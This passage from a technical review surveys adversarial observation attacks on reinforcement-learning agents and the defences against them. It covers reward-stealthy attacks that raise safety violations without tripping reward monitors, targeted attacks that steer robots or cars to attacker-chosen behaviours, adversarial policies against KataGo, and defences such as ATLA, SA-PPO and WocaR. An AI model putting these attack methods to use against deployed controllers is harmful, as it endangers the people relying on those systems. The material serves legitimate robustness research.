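| Ant-Circle | 68 / 1.2 | 232 / 80.6 |

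In each of these tasks, the attack that lowered reward most caused no more violations than the victim committed without an attack, and in some cases fewer. If harm means the violations counted in these tasks, this is strong evidence against the claim that the lowest return is the most harmful outcome.

However, the choice of tasks matters. Liu and colleagues deliberately study problems in which tempting policies exist, because otherwise an agent could be safe just by maximising reward. If a crash ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, an attacker who minimises return has an incentive to cause one. The two tasks missing from the appendix, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, are the two in which the maximum-reward attack lowered the reward. On Drone-Circle, the maximal action difference attack cut the reward by more than half and produced the highest cost in the comparison, so an actual minimum-reward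 attack might have caused many violations there.

### When the maximum-reward attack backfires

Drone-Circle is the clear exception to the pattern. The attack meant to raise the reward lowered it from 707 to 122. It caused a cost of 20, compared with 29 for the adaptive version of the maximal action difference attack and 42 for the plain version.

This couldn't happen with an exact critic. The attacker can always show the true observation, so the observation it picks has an expected action value at least as high as the true one's in every state. The policy improvement theorem then guarantees that the expected discounted return under the attack is at least as high as without it. So the critic or the search must have gone wrong, perhaps because the attack led the drone into states it had rarely visited in training.

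The low cost may also be misleading, because total cost, like return, depends on how long the episode lasts. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports that on Drone-Circle a different attack raised the rate of violations from 0.09 to 0.26 per step as its budget grew. But the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, which reduced the total cost per episode at the larger budgets. Liu and colleagues report only totals. If their drone usually came down after 60 steps, a cost of 20 would mean that it broke the rule in a third of those steps.

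### What if violations had a price?

As with the bomb in the grid, one could reply that the designer should have put a high enough penalty on speeding. With a price λ on each unit of cost, the agent's reward becomes

$$r_{\lambda}=r-\lambda c$$

For the delivery robot, a speeding step is now worth 10 − λ, a moderate step is still worth 6, and a stop is worth 0. What happens depends on the price:

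| Price | What the robot does without an attack | What the return-minimising attacker makes it do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Speeds | Stop |
| Between 4 and 10 | Drives at moderate speed | Stop |
| Above 10 | Drives at moderate speed | Speed |

A speeding penalty of 5 is enough to train a safe robot, but an attacker who minimises the return with that penalty included will still stop the robot instead of making it speed. The reply works only if the penalty is above 10, more than twice what training requires.

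PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods look for the penalty per violation that just keeps the agent within the limit. Here that penalty is 4, so the best safe policy has a penalized return of 620 − 4 × 5 = 600. A robot that speeds at every step has a penalized return of 1,000 − 4 × 100 = 600. The attack therefore multiplies the violations by 20 without changing the penalized return.

We can do the same calculation for Liu and colleagues' results if we hold their attacks fixed and subtract λ times the cost from each reward.

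| Task | Price above which the maximum-reward attack lowers priced return | Price above which it lowers priced return more than the minimum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Drone-Run | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| Ant-Run | 0.09 | 1.79 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.60 | 2.07 |

If each violation carries a penalty of one point, the maximum-reward attack is the stronger of the two on Car-Run and the weaker on the other three tasks. With a penalty of three points, it is the stronger on all four. The attacks are the same in both cases, so a ranking by penalized return partly reflects the designer's choice of penalty.

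A fixed penalty also can't replace a limit in general. The delivery robot always speeds if the penalty is below 4, never speeds if it is above 4, and is indifferent at exactly 4, so no penalty makes it prefer to speed in exactly 5% of steps. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes this point with a two-state example, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy". Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues give a less artificial case in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where a robot must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards for the regions ensures that it learns to do this. They add that suitable weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer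 usually doesn't know.

These arguments are about training, and a tester can use a much larger penalty weight λ than the trainer did. As λ grows, minimising the penalised return becomes the same as maximising cost, so a return-minimising attack would then find the violations. But an attack that stops every delivery would then barely register on this measure. Liu and colleagues prefer to keep reward and cost separate, partly because a combined number is hard to interpret. This seems right for comparing attacks, since anyone who has both numbers can still combine them using any λ.

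### Would a rise in reward go unnoticed?

Liu and colleagues call an attack *reward-stealthy* if it doesn't lower the victim's reward. They reason that an operator can easily monitor speed or distance to the goal, while a safety signal may show no change until something goes wrong.

This assumes that the operator watches only for low rewards. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of an autonomous car, arguing that people notice if it arrives late but that it is hard to decide how early is suspicious. On Car-Run, though, the victim's normal reward had a standard deviation of about 1, and the attack raised the average reward by 64. An alarm for unusual rewards in either direction would catch that immediately. On Ant-Circle, the rise was 46 and the normal standard deviation was 29, so the attack would be much harder to spot in a single episode.

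### Teams of agents

The same combination of steady reward and rising cost appears when several agents share a task. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker who can alter the observations of only some members of a team. The others may compensate, for example by braking when a teammate drives too fast. The study's MinMax attack therefore chooses target actions $a_M$ for the compromised agents that keep the estimated cost high even if the others respond as helpfully as possible:

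$$a_M^{\star}=\arg\max_{a_M}\ \min_{\nu_U}\ Q_c\left(s,a_M,a_U+\nu_U\right)$$

Here $Q_c$ is the estimated future cost, $a_U$ contains the uncompromised agents' normal actions, and $\nu_U$ is their response, which is limited in size. The attacker then searches for small perturbations that bring the compromised agents' actions close to those targets.

In one experiment, the attacker compromised three of six agents working together on a simulated manipulation task with robot hands. The left column lists four methods for training safe teams. Each cell again gives reward, then cost.

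| Victims | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | MinMax (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 507 / 98 | 528 / 123 | 551 / 118 | 538 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 615 / 0 | 624 / 19 | 641 / 9 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 626 / 16 | 630 / 21 | 652 / 16 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 532 / 40 | 547 / 42 | 574 / 47 | 552 / 47 |

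The MinMax attack raised both cost and reward for all four teams, which confirms that harm and reward can rise together. Its advantage over simpler attacks is less convincing, because random noise caused nearly the same cost against MACPO and HASAC-Lag, though it also lowered the reward by 5% to 8%. The study includes no attack that minimises reward, so it doesn't test whether such an attack would have done less harm.

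### Controllers that the attacker can't inspect

The attacks by Liu and colleagues require the victim's network and its critics. The study of black-box robot controllers asks how much an attacker can do with only 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying, plus a simulator of the same task. Its attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a dynamics model on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
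2. The attacker trains an agent of its own in the simulator, along with a network that scores how much a state differs from those in the safe recordings. The score serves as a guess at what the safety rule forbids.
3. At each step of the attack, gradients through all three models find a small perturbation that would lead the attacker's own agent into a high-scoring state.
4. The attacker shows the perturbed observation to the real victim and relies on it to react in a similar way.

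The attack doesn't use the victim's reward, and its effect on reward varied. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the average return was between 247 and 256 at the three budgets tested, compared with 256.5 without an attack. The number of steps above 10 km/h rose from 0.01 to about 12 per episode at the largest budget. This is a clear case of harm at nearly constant return, although the car wasn't speeding for long, since episodes can last up to 1,001 steps.

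On Drone-Run, the return rose with the budget, from 829 to 964, while the cost rose from 9 to 256. This shows that more harm can go with a higher return. But the undefended drone's normal return was 1,137, so an operator comparing the attacked drone with its usual performance would still have seen a drop of at least 15%.

The study also attacked a small physical robot on an indoor track by altering the encoded camera and speed readings that its policy received. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 under random noise. Return would probably have captured this harm, because the robot earns at most 1 point per step over 300 steps and loses 10 for leaving the track. The median run under attack ended after 93 steps, and a run of that length can earn at most 83 points after the penalty.

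### Defending the safety limit

Reward and safety can diverge under defence as well as under attack. Liu and colleagues adapted SA-PPO, a defence from ordinary reinforcement learning, to constrained problems and compared it with agents trained directly under the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack. SA-PPO trains a policy to react similarly to true and perturbed observations, using maximal action difference to find the perturbations. Each cell gives the reward without an attack and then the cost under the maximum-reward attack.

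| Task | Undefended | Adapted SA-PPO | Trained under maximum cost | Trained under maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 12 | 506 / 0 | 498 / 0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 43 | 263 / 13 | 226 / 7 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 615 / 5 | 596 / 2 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 94 | 270 / 9 | 275 / 2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 20 | 600 / 20 | 310 / 11 | 358 / 2 |
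| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 122 / 9 | 123 / 3 |

The adapted SA-PPO kept most of its reward, but its cost exceeded the limit of 5 in every task. It reduced the cost sharply on Car-Run and by almost half on Drone-Run, but not on the other four tasks. Training under the new attacks worked much better but lowered the normal reward by 10% to 56%.

An agent that stays within the cost limit under a perfect maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack with the same budget, because no other attack can cause more cost. The maximum-cost attack used on Drone-Run was not perfect. Agents trained under it had a cost of 3 under that attack, below the limit of 5, but a cost of 13 under the maximum-reward attack. The same thing happened in all three Circle tasks. A developer who tested only with the maximum-cost attack would have wrongly certified these agents as safe.

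The black-box study later tested agents that Liu and colleagues had released and reached almost the opposite conclusion about defences. On Drone-Run, agents trained under the two attacks had costs of 108 and 210, compared with 66 for the undefended agent. A version of SA-PPO that uses maximum-cost perturbations brought the cost down to 0. But the study used a budget of 0.10, nominally four times the budget Liu and colleagues had used to train their drones, and it tested only one agent for each defence. So the results may mainly show that training under an attack doesn't carry over to larger budgets.

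More cautious driving also reduced the harm from attacks. On Car-Run, the black-box study tested some agents trained with FOCOPS that drove more slowly than the usual victim and had returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853. These slower agents had no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the usual victim.

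## What if the attacker wants a particular behaviour?

Some attackers want a particular behaviour from the victim and don't care about its reward or safety rules. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the example of an attacker who steers a self-driving car towards a specific shop, or slows it at one crossing to cause congestion. Such a targeted attack might lower the victim's return, raise it or leave it unchanged.

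### Specifying the target

The simplest behaviour to target is reaching a particular state. In the "enchanting" attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker plans a sequence of actions that ends in the chosen state, then at each step crafts a perturbation that makes the victim take the next planned action.

A target policy specifies what the victim should do everywhere, not just where it should end up. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, compute one fixed mask for each action a. The mask is a pattern of pixel changes that makes the victim take that action whatever is on the screen:

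$$\delta_a=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi(a\mid o+\delta)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of recorded observations. The full version also discourages large masks and leaves the earlier frames in the victim's memory unchanged. During the game, the attacker works out which action the target policy would take and adds that action's mask to the latest frame. According to Schott and colleagues, this takes tens to thousands of passes through the network in advance and none during the attack.

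Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The target policy came from Rainbow, a later algorithm that scores higher in these games, so a successful attack raises the victim's score. If effectiveness meant lost return, this attack would count as worse than no attack, even though it controlled more than 99% of the victim's actions. Hussenot and colleagues use the score as evidence that the victim behaves like the target policy, and stress that they aren't trying to improve DQN. A different behaviour could earn the same score, but that is unlikely here because the victim's actions match the target policy's so closely.

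A fairly high match isn't enough, though. With one setting, the victim took the target action 85% of the time but never reached the target policy's score. If the mismatches are independent, a victim with an 85% match follows the target policy for ten steps in a row only about 20% of the time, compared with about 90% for a victim with a 99% match.

The attacker can supply a reward instead of a policy. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, did this in Pong with a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's end of the screen. They put a second network in front of the victim to perturb its input and trained the pair as a single DQN agent, changing only the new network. Without an attack, the eight victims each hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it as often as agents trained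 from scratch to do so. An attacker can also use this approach for the goal of the enchanting attack, by giving a reward only when the victim reaches the chosen state.

Some targets depend on the order of events. A taxi that never collects its passenger and a taxi that strands the passenger halfway have both failed, but an attacker may want only the second outcome. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, write such targets in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens and when. For example,

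$$P\left(F\,(\text{empty}\wedge\text{passenger})\right)$$

is the probability that the taxi eventually (F) runs out of fuel with a passenger on board. A model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities from a full description of the environment, measures how much this probability changes when FGSM alters one feature of the state, such as the fuel reading. The attacker then uses the feature with the largest effect.

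This method pursues a target only loosely, because FGSM still only pushes the victim away from its preferred action, and the target affects only which feature is attacked. Gross and colleagues therefore also used the model checker to find the best possible attack on each feature. The figures below are changes in the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Altered feature | Best attack on that feature | FGSM on that feature | FGSM on all features |
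|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | Job-done flag | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel reading | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle's position | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Applying FGSM to all features is good at causing collisions, which require only bad driving. It never strands a passenger, because the taxi would have to drive well enough to pick one up first. The taxi did run out of fuel under this attack, but apparently always with nobody on board.

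### RAT: learning the target from comparisons

It is hard to write a reward or a formula for a behaviour like "balance on one leg". Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, let the attacker compare examples instead. The method trains four components together:

1. **Preference model.** The attacker looks at two 50-step recordings, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. A network learns a reward $\hat{r}$ that predicts these choices:

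$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{e^{\sum_t\hat{r}(s^0_t,a^0_t)}}{e^{\sum_t\hat{r}(s^0_t,a^0_t)}+e^{\sum_t\hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}}$$

If the learned rewards add up to 3 for the first recording and 2 for the second, the model gives a 73% probability that the attacker prefers the first.

2. **Intention policy.** A separate agent, $\pi_\theta$, learns to maximise $\hat{r}$ by acting in the environment directly, without going through the victim. Its actions show what the attacker would like the victim to do in each state.

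3. **Adversary.** A third network perturbs the victim's observations within the budget. It learns to make the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[h(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

4. **State weighting.** The weight h(s) determines how much a mismatch in state s counts. RAT estimates how the adversary's next training step would change the victim's behaviour, and scores the result with the intention policy's action values. It then gives more weight to the states that help most.

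RAT collects training data by letting the perturbed victim act for a random number of steps and then switching to the intention policy. The adversary therefore also learns about states the victim would rarely reach by itself.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on a simulated robot arm. In one scenario, the attacker wanted the arm to take an object to a place far from its usual goal. In the other, the attacker wanted the arm to do the opposite of what the victim had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table shows success rates averaged over eight tasks in each scenario.

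| Attack | Reward used to train the attacker | Chosen place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD | Learned from comparisons | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD | True reward | 1% | 23% |
| SA-RL | Learned from comparisons | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL | True reward | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | Learned from comparisons | 85% | 91% |

SA-RL and PA-AD normally minimise the victim's return, but Bai and colleagues retrained both attacks on a reward learned from as many comparisons as RAT received. The table therefore compares three methods of pursuing the same goal, and is not evidence that return-minimising attacks are bad at producing chosen behaviours.

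It is less clear which reward the "true reward" rows use. In the main text it is the reward for the attacker's target task, but in an appendix it is the victim's reward. The main text is probably right, at least for the first scenario. There, SA-RL with the true reward succeeded in 99% of episodes on one task and 100% on another, beating RAT on both. Success meant bringing an object within five centimetres of a chosen point, which an attacker who merely lowered the victim's return would hardly ever do.

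RAT's advantage seems to come mainly from the intention policy. Without it, success fell from 99% to 22% on a drawer task and from 84% to 0% on a faucet task. Removing the state weighting changed success by at most 11 percentage points on the four tasks tested, and raised it on one of them. Unlike SA-RL, RAT can also train through the victim's network.

A program generated the "human preferences" in these experiments from the true reward, without errors. It labelled between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task, and a person would probably need to label more, because people are inconsistent.

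### Is this still return optimisation?

A defender of the return-based view can reply that a targeted attack still optimises a return, only with a different reward. If $r^A$ is the attacker's reward, the attacker solves

$$\max_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r^A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where π∘ν is the victim's behaviour under attack ν. Setting $r^A=-r$ gives the ordinary return-minimising attack.

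Nearly all of the theory still holds under this reply. Russo and Proutiere's construction already allows any such reward, so an optimal attacker still exists and SA-RL can still search for it. PA-AD's boundary theorem also holds, because its proof works for any reward that depends on the true state and the victim's action. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that standard planning methods find optimal attacks in polynomial time, whether the attacker manipulates states, observations, actions or rewards.

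Yamabe and colleagues extend the idea to attackers who can only demonstrate the behaviour they want. Their attack, BIA, trains a second network to distinguish the victim's behaviour from 20 recorded demonstrations, and rewards the attacker when that network misclassifies the victim's behaviour as a demonstration. It needs no access to the victim's parameters. They tested it on ten tasks in which the attacker wanted the opposite of what the victim had learned. The percentages below compare the attacker's total reward with that of policies trained directly on the target tasks.

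| Attack | Share of the target policies' reward |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 21% |
| PGD towards the target action, one step at a time | 33% |
| PA-AD with the attacker's reward | 52% |
| SA-RL with the attacker's reward | 65% |
| BIA | 69% |
| BIA without seeing the victim's actions | 67% |

SA-RL can be a good targeted attack if it is given the right reward. Its poor results in the RAT experiments may reflect the particular victims, settings and budgets used there. The one-step attack did badly, even with full access to the victim's network, because it doesn't plan ahead.

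Some targets are harder to express as expected discounted return. If an attacker receives a reward of 1 when an event first happens, its expected return equals the event's probability, but only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, a 50% chance of an immediate crash gives an expected return of 0.5, while a certain crash ten steps later gives only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the attacker would choose the less likely crash. Targets that depend on the order of events also require a state that records what has happened so far.

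Target policies that choose actions at random are harder still. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to turn left half the time and right half the time at a junction. Any fixed reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes it optimal to turn left every time. BIA avoids this problem by continuing to train its second network, so the reward changes as the victim's behaviour changes. Yamabe and colleagues state their theorem as if a single fixed reward were enough, which seems too strong. When the victim's behaviour matches the target perfectly, the second network's output is the same for both, so every action earns the same reward and the reward no longer favours the right attack.

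Even where the formula fits, the victim's return no longer measures how effective an attack is. Suppose the attacker in the earlier two-state problem earns 1 if the victim waits in state 2 and nothing otherwise. This attacker's best attack causes E and then "wait", which leaves the victim with a return of 7.7. The return-minimising attack causes E and then "fall", which lowers the return to −13 but earns the attacker nothing.

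The reply also makes the original claim much weaker. It replaces "the best attack lowers the victim's return most", which could be false, with "the best attack earns the attacker the highest return", which is close to a definition if we can choose the attacker's reward to suit any goal.

### When the attacker's gain is the victim's loss

A targeted attack can also be a return-minimising attack if the attacker picks a suitable target. Qiaoben and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are much stronger than untargeted ones, but they use targeting to lower return, since their target is a policy trained to collect as little reward as possible.

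The goals also coincide in a two-player game if the attacker is the opponent and the victim's reward depends only on the result. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and there are no draws or discounting, a victim that loses with probability p has an expected return of 1 − 2p, so the attacker lowers that return if and only if it wins more often.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers of this kind in simulated contests between two bodies. The attacker can't tamper with the victim's observations, but the victim does see the attacker's body, so the attacker can influence what it observes by moving. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. These are the blocker's win rates:

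| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against a runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Switching from the normal blocker to the adversarial one lowers the normal runner's expected return from 0.06 to −0.72. The adversarial blocker never stands up, and lies on the ground instead of blocking. (In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the match at once, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre instead, as AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes.) The "blind" runner, which always receives the same typical starting position for its opponent, wins 99% of the time against the adversary. So the adversary wins by changing what the runner sees, without physically stopping it. Blinding the runner is a weak defence, however, because it then loses far more often to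 a normal blocker.

Gleave and other researchers later attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and won more than 97% of games against it. Their adversary doesn't play Go well in general, but it steers the game into positions where KataGo blunders badly. In tests published in 2024, some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

Even in a zero-sum game, the attacker may not want the victim to lose. Pong is zero-sum between its players, but the attacker in the experiments by Tretschk and colleagues isn't a player and wants the ball in the centre. An attack that made the agent miss every ball would give the agent the lowest possible score, but the attacker would get almost no reward.

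### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so there may be no reward function whose return an attacker could lower. Researchers mostly score attacks on them by how often the robot fails its task. Bai and colleagues list targeted attacks on these models as future work.

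*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) scores attacks on smaller imitation-trained policies in the same way. One of these is a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise. When the task was to move a can, it succeeded 99% of the time under random noise and 0% under a perturbation designed against it. When the task was to lift an object, it still succeeded 97% of the time under the same kind of attack, probably because that task tolerates larger errors.

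A success rate is the expected undiscounted return of an agent that earns 1 for finishing its task, so these studies still measure a form of return. A large fall, from 99% to 0%, can mean that the robot drops the can, stops moving or puts the can exactly where the attacker wants it. To tell these outcomes apart, a tester has to choose a target in advance and count how often the robot reaches it, as Bai and colleagues did.

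### Defending against an unknown goal

The defender usually doesn't know what the attacker wants. Yamabe and colleagues therefore look for a limit on the attacker's gain that holds for every goal. Let ΔJ be the amount by which an attack raises the attacker's expected discounted return, and let $\bar{R}$ be the largest reward the attacker can earn in one step. Then

$$\left(\frac{\Delta J}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar{R}}\right)^2\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t)\right)\right]$$

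Like Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost return, this limit is low when perturbations barely change the victim's action probabilities. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01 at every step, the attacker can gain at most about 14 times $\bar{R}$. If the divergence were not limited, an attacker whose rewards lie between 0 and $\bar{R}$ could gain up to 100 times $\bar{R}$.

The factor γᵗ makes early steps count most in this limit. Yamabe and colleagues' defence, TDRT, therefore penalises sensitivity to perturbations more strongly at the start of an episode than later. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 200 is 13% of the initial penalty. They compared TDRT with SA-PPO, which applies the same penalty at every step, and with agents trained against return-lowering attackers. The table shows the attacker's reward from the most successful of six attacks, again as a share of what the target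 policies earned over ten tasks.

| Victim | Attacker's share |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 71% |
| Trained against SA-RL | 63% |
| Trained against PA-AD | 54% |
| SA-PPO | 17% |
| TDRT | 28% |

Training against attackers who lower return helped only a little, on average, against targeted attackers. On one faucet task, training against SA-RL even raised the targeted attacker's reward from 3,031 to 4,383. Penalising sensitivity worked much better because it doesn't require guessing the attacker's goal.

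TDRT looks worse than SA-PPO here because of a single task. When the attacker wanted to close a drawer, the attack earned 4,860 points against TDRT and 4 against SA-PPO. Without that task, the shares are 20% for TDRT and 19% for SA-PPO. In normal use, TDRT agents earned 28% more than SA-PPO agents, averaged over the tasks, although the gain was about 10% or less on half of them. TDRT's focus on early steps also assumes that the attacker values early success. An attacker who only cares about where an object ends up could wait until the victim reaches states where training has protected it less.

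Training against one targeted attack doesn't necessarily protect against another. Gross and colleagues retrained their taxi for 5,000 episodes under the attack on its job-done flag. That attack stopped working, but attacks on each of the other features could then cause the same unwanted outcome with certainty.

Yamabe and colleagues call TDRT the first defence designed specifically for attacks on behaviour, but *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) had already described one for attackers who alter the agent's actions instead of its observations. That defence combined adversarial training with transfer learning and halved the rate at which an attacker drove the agent to a chosen goal. The hardened agents relied on frequent extreme actions, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge isn't ideal for smooth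 control.

Bai and colleagues also used RAT to train more robust agents, but they scored those agents by average reward under attack, the kind of measure they had criticised as too generic. By that measure, RAT was the strongest of three attacks against only 5 of the 16 hardened agents they tested. Average reward doesn't measure how often RAT still produced the target behaviour.

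## Does training against return-lowering attacks make policies robust?

Training against attackers who lower return gave little protection against attackers with other goals. Its usual purpose is narrower, which is to keep the victim's own return high under attack. The defender looks for the policy that does best against its own strongest attacker:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

Here ν ranges over every attack within the budget. If a policy's return is 3,000 under the attack that lowers it most, its return is at least 3,000 under every other such attack, including those nobody has invented yet. No other training target gives this guarantee, and it is the best argument for training against the attack that lowers return most.

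The guarantee depends on finding the true minimum return, and trained attackers often miss it. Training the policy against one attacker can make this worse, because the policy learns to defeat that attacker and may keep weaknesses that the attacker never finds.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

The best-known version is alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with SA-RL. It repeats two steps:

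1. The attacker stays fixed while the agent plays on perturbed observations, and PPO updates the agent to earn more reward.
2. The agent stays fixed while an SA-RL attacker practises on it, and PPO updates the attacker to lower the agent's reward.

Against a fixed attacker, the same observation can come from several true states, and earlier observations help the agent work out which state it is in. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents whose network has a memory (an LSTM). A third version adds a smoothness penalty like the one in SA-PPO.

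Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of six types of attack. These included SA-RL but not PA-AD, which didn't exist yet.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness only) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
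| Against a one-step critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against a weak attacker can make a policy less robust. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained against the one-step critic attack had lower worst rewards than agents with no defence. Agents trained with ATLA did better than the critic-trained agents in every environment, so the choice of attacker matters.

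But ATLA's best results depend heavily on the smoothness penalty, which is unrelated to return. The penalty raised the worst reward from 716 to 3,765 on Ant, but by only 20 points on Walker2d. SA-RL has to choose far more numbers on Ant than on Walker2d, so the attacker that ATLA trained against on Ant was probably weak.

Sun and colleagues later exposed the problem by using PA-AD to attack agents trained with the full version of ATLA. They then trained new agents by the same alternating method, but with PA-AD as the attacker, and called this PA-ATLA.

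| Body | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The ATLA agent on Ant kept 70% of its normal reward under SA-RL, the attack it trained against, but only 4% (220) under PA-AD. Testing it only with SA-RL would have made it look fairly robust. Its reward of 220 was still better than the undefended agent's −2,580 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA raised the reward under PA-AD to 2,986, or 55% of normal.

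On all four bodies, each kind of agent did better than the other under the attack it had trained against, though the gaps under SA-RL are small. SA-RL and PA-AD have the same objective, so this pattern couldn't occur if both searches always found the strongest attack. On Hopper, PA-ATLA's lowest reward came from SA-RL, which it hadn't trained against. So a PA-ATLA agent may also have weaknesses that a future attack will expose.

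### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) presents WocaR, a method that does not require training an attacker. A false observation changes which action the agent takes but not what that action leads to, so WocaR can learn about what would happen under attack from the agent's ordinary experience.

WocaR first works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state. It does this by computing upper and lower limits on the policy network's outputs over all allowed observations. Call this set of actions $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$. A second critic then learns the worst-case value of each action by repeatedly applying

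$$\underline{Q}(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

This critic uses the worst action that an attacker could cause in the next state s′, rather than the action that the policy takes there. Liang and colleagues prove that the repeated update converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack if the set of actions an attacker could cause is exact. The computed set may include some actions that no attacker could cause, which makes the estimate too low and therefore safe. The proof doesn't cover errors in the critic's network.

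For example, suppose that "cross" in the earlier two-state problem earns 10 instead of 4. The ordinary value of E is then 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and that of G is 10, so an agent that ignores attacks chooses E. If an attacker can cause "fall", the worst-case value of E is −13. G ends the episode, so its worst-case value is still 10. An agent that adds κ times the worst-case value to the ordinary value switches from E to G once κ is above about 0.17.

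Preferring G doesn't help if the attacker can force E in the first state. WocaR therefore adds a smoothness penalty that makes actions harder to force. It weights the penalty by the gap between the highest and lowest action values in each state, so the penalty is largest where a wrong action would lose the most return.

In the Atari game BankHeist, agents trained with SA-DQN, the smoothness method for Q-learning, scored 1,245 points without an attack, 1,176 under ten-step PGD and 489 under PA-AD. Their resistance to PGD was therefore a poor guide to the worst case. A WocaR agent scored 1,220 points without an attack and 754 under PA-AD. WocaR also needed half as many training steps as ATLA methods on three of the four simulated bodies, and three quarters as many on Ant.

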